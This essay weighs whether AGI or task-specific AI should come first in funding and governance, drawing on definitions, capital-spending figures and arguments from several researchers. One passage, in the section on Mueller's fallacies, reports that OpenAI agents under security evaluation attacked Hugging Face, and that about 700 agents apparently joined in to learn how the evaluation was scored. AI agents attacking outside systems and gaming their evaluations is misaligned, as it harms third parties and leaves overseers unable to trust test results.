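# Should AGI or Task-Specific AI Come First? Setting Global Priorities for AI Investment and Governance

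## What is being compared: AGI, task-specific AI and two kinds of priority

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Task-specific AI, or narrow AI, does one task or a few closely related tasks, such as finding cancer in medical scans. Governments, research funders, companies and international bodies have to decide which kind of AI should get their limited money, computing power, skilled staff and political attention first.

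That decision has two parts. An investment priority is a view about what should get money, computing power and talent first, while a governance priority is a view about what should get laws, oversight and diplomatic attention first. Settling one doesn't settle the other, though people often argue as if it did. The labels are also hard to apply, because experts disagree about whether AGI already exists, and many systems now on sale don't fit well as either AGI or task-specific AI.

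### Task-specific systems and general-purpose models

AlphaFold, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is a standard example of task-specific AI. A biologist gives it a protein's sequence of amino acids, and it predicts the three-dimensional shape the protein folds into. In an April 2025 column in the Taipei Times, the journalist Gideon Lichfield grouped it with Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess program, as a system that went far beyond human ability at a single task. AlphaFold's creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, but it cannot draft a grant application or book a flight. They designed it for one task and had a clear measure of success, since they could compare its predictions with protein shapes that laboratories had already measured.

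A general-purpose model can do many tasks that its developers did not specifically build it to do. One example is GPT-6 Astra, a large language model that OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. It writes software, solves mathematical problems, browses the web and operates a computer.

Large language models get this breadth from training on a narrow task, predicting the next word in a passage of text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, gave Musser the usual explanation for this in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American. Predicting text well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that learns to do it can respond to an open-ended range of requests.

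Lichfield would still call such models narrow. He wrote that a model might pass a bar exam but botch turning a client's conversation into a legal brief. Models have improved a great deal since then, though their abilities remain uneven.

Part of this disagreement goes away if we treat breadth and level of ability as separate scales, as Musser suggests. A pocket calculator is superhuman but extremely narrow. The first large language models were general, even though they were barely articulate. Most people who talk about AGI mean something high on both scales, and many possible systems fall between that and AlphaFold. Because generality is a matter of degree, where to draw the line between "general" and "not general" is a choice.

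### Why AGI has no agreed threshold

The release of GPT-6 Astra renewed the argument over what counts as AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to the AGI era, and within days Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. A week after the release, the AGI Society observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The society, which has links to the field's conference and journal, added that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

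OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, breaks this definition into three conditions: the system must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and do it with a high degree of autonomy. None of these requires consciousness or human-like thinking. OpenAI's leaders still differ in how they talk about AGI. Shortly before the Astra release, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling it an extremely vague term.

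In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) instead define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They adapt psychologists' tests of human ability to cover ten broad abilities, including reading and writing, mathematics, working memory, long-term memory and speed. The result is an AGI Score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. An advantage of this score is that it measures generality by degree.

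The score is a simple average of the ten results, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets strength in one ability conceal the complete absence of another. A system with full marks on nine abilities and nothing on the tenth would score 90%. If the missing ability were storing new long-term memories, the system could not learn a job the way a new employee does, and 90% would badly misrepresent it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the definition literally and requires parity across the whole profile. The 2024–2025 systems it considers do not meet that requirement, and long-term memory storage is one of their prominent gaps.

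In a comment in the journal *Nature* early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued the opposite, that current large language models already are AGI. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they first set out what general intelligence does not require: perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like design, or abilities beyond the human range. No individual person meets all of those standards, yet nobody denies that people have general intelligence.

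They then look for evidence in three tiers of increasing difficulty. The first covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert tier, covers gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, the superhuman tier, covers revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. They judge that the leading models meet the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would hold machines to a higher standard than people.

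Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project think tank and chairs an AGI panel for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly, disagrees. In *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority* (2025), he wrote that AGI did not yet exist. He classes generative AI as narrow AI, along with AI for cancer diagnosis, and puts AI agents in a grey area between narrow and general AI. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that could edit its own code to become more intelligent and could pursue novel problems autonomously.

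This is less a dispute about facts than it looks, because Chen and colleagues could agree with Glenn on everything a given model can do and still disagree about what to call it. Chen and colleagues hold that autonomy adds nothing to a system's intelligence, while both Glenn and OpenAI's charter include autonomy in the definition of AGI. The gap narrows further in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the slides Glenn (2026) prepared for the UN council in May, which divide AGI into early, middle and later stages. Glenn places self-rewriting code in the middle stage and concedes that some people think the early stage is already here.

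A law that applied only to "AGI" would cover today's leading chatbots on the San Diego reading but nothing on Glenn's 2025 reading. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, counts 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI and warns that a poorly chosen term can undo a law. In one of its examples, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" in the 1990s and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary progress in chips kept overtaking that figure, and officials had to update it six times within a decade.

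### Why the choice is seldom between two pure types

Developers can turn a general-purpose model into a nearly task-specific one by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. A hospital group might fine-tune a general model on several years of its own radiology reports and let staff use it only to draft new ones. The group would regard the result as a task-specific tool and could test it as one, although most of the computing would have gone into training the original general model.

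General systems can also use specialised ones. Musser notes that language models can now call on other programs for tasks they do poorly. A general model could send a protein sequence to a specialised structure predictor, then explain the answer to a chemist. That could count as a success for either general or specialised AI, depending on which part one looks at, but a funder who paid for only one of the two would not have got the result.

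A test score can depend on what is counted as part of the system. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The AGI Society draws a similar distinction about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model produced the proof and Astra then formalised and verified it, so the result doesn't show that either model could have done all of this alone.

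In practice, a ministry or foundation mostly decides how to divide its spending between broad models that others can adapt and specialised data and programs, and how tightly to limit the finished product.

### Two priorities, four combinations

Either AGI or task-specific AI could come first in investment, and either could come first in governance, which gives four positions. The table names the closest proponent of each position, where there is one.

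| | Govern AGI and the most general models first | Govern task-specific and other AI now in use first |
|---|---|---|
| Build general systems first | Sam Altman of OpenAI comes close | No clear holder of both halves |
| Build task-specific systems first | Advocates of tool AI | Gideon Lichfield comes close |

Support for governing AGI first is a poor guide to where a person wants the money to go. Altman runs a company whose declared aim is AGI, and Glenn quotes him as expecting that the world may need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate AI. Advocates of tool AI want systems limited in generality, autonomy or capability so that people keep control of them, and many want AGI governed first because they do not want anyone to build it, or at least not soon. They could back the same licensing law as Altman in the hope that it would slow or prevent AGI, while he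 would see the licence as a condition of going ahead.

Glenn belongs in the left-hand column, but his row is less clear. He wants national licensing, a UN convention and possibly a UN agency for AGI, and he expects enormous benefits in medicine, education and science if the transition goes well. He does not say that funders should put AGI ahead of specialised tools.

The governance priorities in the right-hand column have plenty of support. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, says in a statement reproduced on Glenn's slides that the panel's members worry much more about current harms, concentration of power, inequality and human rights than about loss of control. He reports that both members with industry ties and ordinary academics resist considering the more hypothetical risks. These views on risk don't show what the members would fund.

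Lichfield comes closer to a full position. He suspects that specialised systems would be cheaper and more reliable for most needs, calls talk of AGI a distraction at best, and wants policymakers to ask what a given system does. The remaining cell, general systems first and present-day harms first, has only partial supporters. Mark Zuckerberg supports the investment half. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) quoted him on progress "toward delivering personal superintelligence for everyone".

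### Abilities and spending in late 2026

General-purpose models are now very strong on problems with clear rules and checkable answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its scores are lower on tasks that more closely resemble an ordinary job. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as closer to real office processes. Both sides of the AGI dispute can cite these results. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, cautions that even a perfect score on its test would not prove AGI.

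The companies behind such models are spending at a pace with few precedents. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the forecasts that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta gave investors in October and gets $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. According to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026), the 2026 total is nearly three times the 2024 total.

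Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives a larger figure of $828 billion. It uses the top of each company's range and includes up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The rest is $220 billion from Amazon, up to $205 billion from Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion from Microsoft and up to $145 billion from Meta. These are forecasts with a quarter of the year left, and they may not be met. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, although *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that the company's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

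Very little of this money can be assigned cleanly to AGI or to task-specific AI. Most of it buys chips, networking equipment and buildings, and the same data centre can train a language model one month and run a specialised model the next. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, told investors in March that being able to move capacity to wherever the company needs it is "incredibly important" (Alphabet, 2026). She said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing power, or slightly more, would go to its cloud business this year, where customers decide what to run. Search and Waymo's driverless cars, which are task-specific AI, draw on the rest. She described the Gemini models as supporting the whole company. Amazon's spending is also hard to divide, because its cloud arm, which took $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, sells ordinary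 computing as well as AI.

The companies' stated aims do not settle the matter either. Meta talks about superintelligence, but Fitzgerald, who counts how often each company mentions the word, has recorded no mentions by Amazon or Google. Glenn writes that the largest research and development investments in history now focus on creating AGI. The sums are large enough to fit that claim, but the $828 billion also pays for web hosting, search results and robot taxis, and none of these totals separates out spending on making models more general.

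## The case for putting task-specific AI first

Two independent arguments support putting task-specific AI first. The practical one starts from the fact that most governments and foundations cannot spend nearly as much on AI as Amazon or Microsoft. The other holds that AGI is a poor goal, whatever it costs. The two researchers who proposed that AI is a "normal technology" do not call for preferring narrow systems, although their idea seems to support both arguments.

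### Five premises and a conclusion

The practical argument runs as follows:

1. Task-specific systems cost less than general ones.
2. They are easier to train, because developers can measure success at a defined task.
3. They use less energy.
4. They are easier to govern.
5. They can meet urgent needs, for example in medicine or farming.
6. Therefore task-specific systems should come first.

The conclusion depends most heavily on the premise about urgent needs. A system could be cheap, easy to train, light on electricity and simple to regulate, and still do nothing that anyone needs. The conclusion can still hold without some of the advantages in cost, training, energy and governability. If a model for spotting crop disease used as much electricity as a chatbot, a farm ministry might still choose it on price. The advantages also overlap. Electricity is part of a system's running cost, so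 low energy use is a separate advantage only where the funder also cares about emissions or the local grid.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a general system might meet the same needs equally well, just as soon and at a similar cost. A hospital that can adapt a model that a company has already trained has little reason to care what the training cost. The argument therefore needs a comparison of task-specific and general systems for each need, and a value judgement that urgent needs outrank larger benefits that may come later. A funder who expects AGI to cure most diseases within ten years could accept all five premises and still reject that judgement.

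A regulator can write a test for a system with one purpose, which is a reason to build task-specific AI first. *The wicked nature of AGI* (2025), which applies a theory of hard-to-define policy problems to AGI, contrasts narrow AI with systems that would have no task-specific limits or predefined purposes. If these general systems are harder to govern, they may need lawyers and inspectors sooner, so the ease of testing task-specific AI is not a reason to regulate it first.

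The training premise is weaker than it looks, because a narrow task can be very hard to learn. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare two cases in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess better than any person in a few hours of games against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades. A car can't practise as freely as a chess program, which can lose a million games without hurting anyone. Tasks are easier to learn when they have a clear measure of success and allow cheap, safe practice, and many single tasks offer neither.

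Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the easiest tasks to test tend to be the least like real professional work. Sorting legal requests by area of law has clearer right answers than preparing a legal filing, but automating filings would change the profession far more. A funder who chose projects because success was easy to measure could end up with many sorting tools and few that met an urgent need.

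### Marwala's argument for efficient AI in Africa

In *AI Efficiency* (2025), Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, applies the cost and energy premises to Africa. He writes that training a leading model often costs tens of millions of dollars, so only the richest companies and research institutions can do it. Cheaper AI, he argues, would let African researchers, entrepreneurs and policymakers apply it to farming, health care and climate resilience.

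His main proposal is knowledge distillation, in which a large "teacher" model is used to train a smaller "student" model that gives similar results with far less computation. He also recommends better simulation methods. Ordinary Monte Carlo simulation estimates a quantity by drawing a very large number of random samples, and more efficient versions reach a usable answer with less computation. His remaining proposals concern hardware, and include chips designed for AI and models that run on a phone or local machine instead of in a distant data centre.

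All of this supports efficient AI, which is not quite the same as task-specific AI. A small model distilled from a large one can be nearly as general. Marwala praises DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for making large language models cheaper, and he doesn't discuss AGI. Distillation also requires a large model to start from, and somebody has to pay for it. An African ministry can sensibly put small systems first partly because companies elsewhere are putting large ones first.

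Urgency can also be a reason not to put task-specific AI first. In a 2023 lecture, *Resistance Is Futile*, Marwala said that South Africa's poverty and inequality make the danger of failing to keep pace with AI profound. A country that paid only for tools to meet its current needs might save money but still fall behind.

Marwala wants people to judge AI by its efficiency and resourcefulness instead of its size. His approach frees a government from a vision of the future that it did not help create. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Development, Knowledge Politics and Imagining the Future of AI in Africa*, stories of a single path towards AGI have dominated discussion of AI's future for several years. In *Is our embrace of AI naïve*, the physicist Johan Hansson (2026) makes a related argument that scientists should build their own AI tools because they could control them better.

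### Defining the public goal first

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) starts with what the public needs and works back from there to the technology. Its nine contributors, who include Jeff Dean of Google and the computer scientist David Patterson, interviewed two dozen experts in fields from labour economics to security. They propose 18 concrete milestones for AI research aimed at the common good and five guidelines for choosing what to build.

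Some advocates of task-specific AI want systems that make people more productive rather than replace them, partly because a person working alongside a system can catch its mistakes. They would direct AI towards fields where lower prices lead people to buy much more. Programmers, for example, became far more productive between 1970 and 2020, yet their number in the United States grew 11-fold. By contrast, people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, and American farm jobs fell fourfold between 1940 and 2020.

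Under the remaining guidelines, developers should first automate drudgery, such as a doctor's insurance paperwork or a teacher's record-keeping. They should also consider where a system will be used, because poor countries are short of the experts whose jobs rich countries worry about losing. A "healthcare aide" that extended what nurses could do would matter most where there are few physicians. In high-stakes fields, developers should evaluate systems with methods as strict as randomised controlled trials and keep monitoring them after release.

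This is the best available answer to the worry about easy measurement, since it starts with an important need and then requires a rigorous test. It doesn't establish that the system should be narrow. A nurse sees many kinds of patient, and a tool that could help with most of them might well need a general-purpose model. Cuéllar and colleagues also recommend multilingual models on smartphones as a way to provide education and information in poorer countries. A funder can specify the task precisely and let engineers decide how general the system should be.

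They say AGI deserves the tremendous attention it gets, and they also do not rank it below their own projects. They leave it aside because their subject is current and near-term AI. They add that progress towards AGI may speed up both the benefits and the risks they describe.

### Six traps in the pursuit of AGI

The objection to AGI as a goal is more radical, because it would stand even if money were plentiful. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make this case most fully in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper by 16 researchers from universities, companies and non-profits. A north-star goal is a single aim that guides a whole field. The researchers argue that AGI worsens six existing "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals.

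The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word and assume they have the same goal. The argument over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI is a good later example.

When researchers test for something they haven't defined, nobody can show that they were wrong, a problem called "supercharging bad science." One research team credited a model with "imagination" because it could connect particular objects with a wider visual context, but didn't ask whether that matched what the word means in people. A related fault is to explore data without a fixed hypothesis and later present the findings as a test of one.

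Researchers fall into the trap of "presuming value-neutrality" when they treat a choice about values as a technical matter. Any definition of intelligence involves a view about which abilities are worth having. Critics argue that proposals for a mathematical measure of "universal intelligence" fall into this trap by leaving that view unexamined.

A "goal lottery" occurs when luck or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal that its merits don't justify. In AI, for example, industry once committed heavily to expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. Researchers meanwhile neglected neural networks for decades, for reasons that turned out to be mistaken. Neural networks now underlie almost every prominent AI system. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see a similar danger in OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Economic value gives companies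 a strong incentive to pursue a goal, but it doesn't show that the goal is good science or good for society.

Developers run up "generality debt" when they rely on a tool's flexibility to avoid deciding what it is for. The term comes from technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for later when they take a shortcut now. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a system advertised as able to learn and act in any environment has no standard conditions, so the hospital or school that buys it has to work out what it should do and how to check that it does. The word "general" is also ambiguous. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find eight meanings for it in machine learning, including the number of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it accepts and its success with situations absent from its training.

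Their last trap, "normalized exclusion", is leaving affected communities and other disciplines out of the choice of goals. AGI is supposed to serve everyone, yet press reports in December 2024 described an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied achieving AGI to $100 billion in profits. Few of the people AGI would affect had any say in that agreement. The cost of computing further narrows the group that can choose the goals, because even leading universities have only a fraction of the computing power that the large companies use.

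Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should state their scientific, engineering and social goals in highly specific terms. The field should pursue many goals by many routes, which could mean spreading computing power more evenly among them. And more people should help set the goals, including users, experts from other fields and the workers who label training data.

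### Whether a vague goal is useless

The history of AI gives some reason to doubt that a field needs a clear ultimate goal. The field has aimed for human-level intelligence in some form for 70 years, as Lichfield noted in the Taipei Times, and the people pursuing it produced Deep Blue and AlphaFold along the way. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind and helped create AlphaFold, was predicting human-level AI within five to ten years. A laboratory can evidently hold a vague long-term ambition while working on a well-defined intermediate problem. A critic could reply that AlphaFold succeeded because its problem was well defined and that the ambition contributed nothing, and the history doesn't settle that.

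By the critics' own standards, disagreement about a concept doesn't disqualify it. They accept that privacy and fairness are contested, and they cite with approval the view that disagreement about privacy is useful because it lets the idea adapt. AGI differs mainly in the resources that people commit in its name, since a dispute over what "fairness" means doesn't determine where most of a field's computing power goes.

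Another reply is that a better definition of AGI could solve the problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, but they argue that people value AGI largely because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that "intelligence" and "generality" sound so beneficial that careful definitions won't stop the hype. The ten-ability score that Hendrycks and colleagues published later in 2025 makes the target much more specific but doesn't make room for other targets.

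They therefore propose something weaker than a rule that task-specific AI comes first. A field with many goals could still include AGI among them. If one goal already takes most of the computing, their argument supports moving some of it to others, and that may be all a research council needs to know to divide a budget.

Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* cites an early 2025 survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% preferred to put AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. The question wasn't about task-specific AI, though, and a general system could also meet that description. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That forecast predates the models of 2026 and deserves less weight now than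 the statement of priorities.

### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, denies that AGI is a coherent goal. He first argued this in a paper that the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024) summarises. In December 2025, the *Journal of Cyber Policy* published his article calling AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. He argues against the fear that AGI could wipe out humanity, which he traces to the fallacies of unlimited generality, anthropomorphism and omnipotence.

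The alleged fallacy of generality is the belief that a machine could have an all-purpose intelligence like a person's. If Mueller means that no machine could do everything, few people would disagree. If he means that one machine can't perform well across a wide range of intellectual work, GPT-6 Astra's results are evidence against his claim, though its weaker scores on office tasks show that its generality is uneven.

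Anthropomorphism is the mistake of crediting machines with human goals, desires and an instinct for self-preservation. Avoiding it is sound advice about language, and Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, similarly argues that "broken metaphors" misdirect public concern and derail law. But a machine can cause harm without having desires. Sinha blames the alarm of September 2026 partly on an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents joined in, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The attack is just as serious when described without reference to a rogue mind.

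Rennie Naidoo, who teaches information systems in Johannesburg, writes in Wits University's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* (2026) that AI can do great harm without ambitions of its own if people give an unreliable system access and authority without proper oversight.

The alleged fallacy of omnipotence is the belief that a machine with superior powers of calculation would gain almost unlimited power over the world. Mueller's argument is stronger here, since calculation alone doesn't build factories or win elections. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, goes further, arguing that nobody knows how to build a machine too capable for people to control, and that larger language models won't get there without many more technical innovations. He thinks the hope that models will design far better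 successors is a way of avoiding the technical questions.

Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the claims that AI will soon improve itself, surpass people and transform the world each combine a view about direction with a view about speed and scale, so someone can doubt the speed and still accept the direction. Many well-informed people, including AI pioneers and forecasters with strong records, take these claims seriously, and a government would be unwise to plan as though only charlatans believed them.

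If Mueller is right about all three, he has weakened one reason for governing AGI first. But he has given little reason to buy narrow systems, because a general-purpose model with modest powers and no desires could still be the best value for a school or a tax office.

### Whether talk of AGI shields companies

The AI Now Institute (2025), a research organisation critical of large technology companies, focuses more on the effects of talking about AGI than on whether AGI is possible. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else by default.

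It describes several ways this protects companies. If AGI is inevitable because a rival will build it if one company doesn't, governments have an excuse to leave present systems alone. A promise of future solutions can also justify present harms. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate by arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change. By that reasoning, data centres should expand because AGI has the best chance of solving it. Enthusiasts for earlier technologies at least had to explain how a product would fix the problem. Finally, AGI gives technical experts authority in fields they don't know well, so nurses and other workers are subjected to changes they should be helping to plan.

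Sinha recounts that in September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever wins it wins. Naidoo wants to return to ordinary questions about who controls the infrastructure, who approves a system's use, who checks what it produces, and who is accountable when it goes wrong.

Knowing who gains from talk of AGI doesn't show how close AGI is, because a company can profit from a true prediction. The AI Now Institute relied on a stronger claim, that AI cannot create and can only compress and remix what people have made. That claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem.

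The historical warning against pursuing general AI is also ambiguous. In the 1980s the US government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to advance AI in general, which failed to meet its own goals. The AI Now Institute notes that the programme, like today's companies, relied on scaling up computing power and data. Yet Cuéllar and colleagues attribute the 2012 breakthrough in neural networks to the same approach, using machines 10,000 times faster and 10,000 times as much labelled data. The programme's failure is a good reason for caution about timing, but it is weak evidence that the approach could never work.

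Talk of powerful AI has also led to government action. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were more worried about government overreach than inaction. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they pointed to the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and to rumours of licensing for AI companies.

The demand for evidence is the part of this case that survives. A funder can ask what an AGI project will achieve with the money, by when, and who is accountable if it falls short, just as it would for a cancer-screening tool.

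### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to planning around AGI. They treat AI as a "normal technology", meaning that people and institutions remain in control of it and its effects arrive over decades. Their use of the term includes technologies with major effects, such as electricity and the internet. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) presents this view as distinct from both dismissing AI as hype and expecting superintelligence.

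Their reason is that a new method has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Researchers invent it, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations then rearrange their work around them. Each stage can only happen so fast. Electricity is the main precedent. Its benefits barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with a motor until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

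So AI's effects can be slow even when technical progress is rapid. Narayanan and Kapoor had never predicted that AI's abilities would stall, so they were puzzled that their essay became more popular after GPT-5 disappointed people (*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, 2025). For the same reason, the mathematical results of 2026 don't refute their view. Software is a better test, since programmers took up AI early. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan observed that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

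Governments should help people adopt AI, because the benefits aren't automatic. They can pay for training, open up public data, improve the electricity grid and clarify the law. When the US aviation regulator set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly.

The other policy is resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Resilience against cyberattacks means finding and repairing flaws in hospitals and power grids, and resilience against biological attacks includes screening orders for synthetic DNA. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that a defence that relies on restricting access fails all at once when a model leaks.

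The writer Derek Thompson accepts the economic part of this argument but rejects the part about safety. He argues that AI's dangers can surprise even its developers, which may justify governments in stopping companies from releasing a product. Slow adoption offers little protection here because, as Kapoor and Narayanan agree, an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. But they answer that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones, so restrictions gain only a little time. Society coped with computer worms through better software and faster repairs, without restricting access to computers.

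That reply is persuasive against relying on restrictions alone, but it is weaker as a plan, because Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have underinvested in resilience and that the US government is bad at the patient coordination resilience requires. A delay of a few months could be valuable if defenders used it well, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release might provide one.

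### Why this is not a preference for narrow systems

Narayanan and Kapoor think computing has always advanced by becoming more general. They describe this progress as a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort needed to make a computer do something new. Machine learning replaced hand-written instructions with examples, and large language models then made it almost trivial to build a translation program. Putting narrow systems first would slow this progress. Narayanan and Kapoor do not aim to slow it, and their guide applies the argument to every kind of AI.

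They do agree with supporters of task-specific AI on some points. For jobs that demand superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they favour tightly limited automated tools under human supervision. They also accept that a general method doesn't remove the work of building a reliable product for a particular workplace, where much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten and mistakes are expensive. The systems that recommend posts on social media use increasingly general models but can still need around a million lines of surrounding code.

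Elsewhere, Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly limit what a system may do, not what it is capable of. One principle they borrow is least privilege, which gives a system access only to what its job requires. A hospital could use a very general model to draft radiology reports but deny it access to prescriptions, billing and the open internet. Advocates of tool AI would often want to limit the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour making powerful models widely available, including open ones, so that defenders have them and a few companies don't control the market.

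A ministry that followed them would compare a general and a specialised product on the same ward, buy whichever worked better, and spend heavily on training nurses to use it, whereas one committed to narrow systems would have excluded the general product before the trial.

Their framework could still fail at the far end of the ladder. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says it is deeply wrong to view AI as merely a new tool, but allows that the framework's policies may be right because defensive abilities have to keep up with offensive ones. The 2025 guide expressed doubt that AI improving itself would lead to superintelligence, since many limits on a system's power lie outside the system. But in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement. By September he was calling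 a fully closed loop, in which AI develops better AI without people, a more important and tractable target for regulation than computing-power thresholds.

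## The case for building general systems first

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, believes that the discontinuity Narayanan allows for has already begun. On October 17, 2026, he lectured to economists, bankers and policymakers at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank in Bangkok. "The singularity is here," Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 477*, the issue of his newsletter containing the lecture. By singularity he means a period when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up.

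OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) describes a world in which everyone has help with almost any cognitive task. The developers' case for building general systems combines four claims: skills learned on one task help with others, one system can handle tasks too rare for a specialist, a system that does research would speed up every field, and whoever holds back will fall behind.

### Skills that carry over

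Clark's clearest example of a skill carrying over is that as models got better at writing software, they also got much better at both defending and attacking computer systems, which many people would have preferred to avoid. He adds that recent advances in mathematics, biology and robotics mostly draw on the same underlying frontier model.

He also cites Humanity's Last Exam, a test covering subjects from chemistry to classical literature. The best score rose from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7% in October 2026, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) points out that the later model used tools, which matters when comparing results. Scores like these show breadth, but they don't prove that skills transfer, because a developer could get the same result by training one model separately on chemistry and literature.

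Clark's *Import AI 482* describes a test in which researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave AI agents a sample of unknown material and a heat simulator that sometimes left out real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample. Each agent had to design its own heating experiments and report the material's properties with realistic margins of error. When the simulator left out physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both general-purpose models, were reliable at their default settings.

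Transfer to visual reasoning is still incomplete. Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark from the companies Elorian and Scale AI, tests the ability to infer things from a picture or video, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People score 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra scores 53.6%. Clark is impressed that language models do this well, because many people expected such questions to need a different kind of system with a built-in model of space. But a company choosing software for a warehouse robot would probably care more about the gap of almost 40 points.

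Transfer could also undermine a policy of building only narrow systems. AISafety.info's *Why might people build AGI rather than better narrow AIs?* warns that developers who train a system on a task requiring broad knowledge of the world might make it more general than they intended.

### Tasks too rare for a specialist

AISafety.info argues that building a separate narrow system for every task would be slow and extremely expensive. Each system needs data, a test and people to maintain it, so developers rarely build one for a task that comes up a few times a year.

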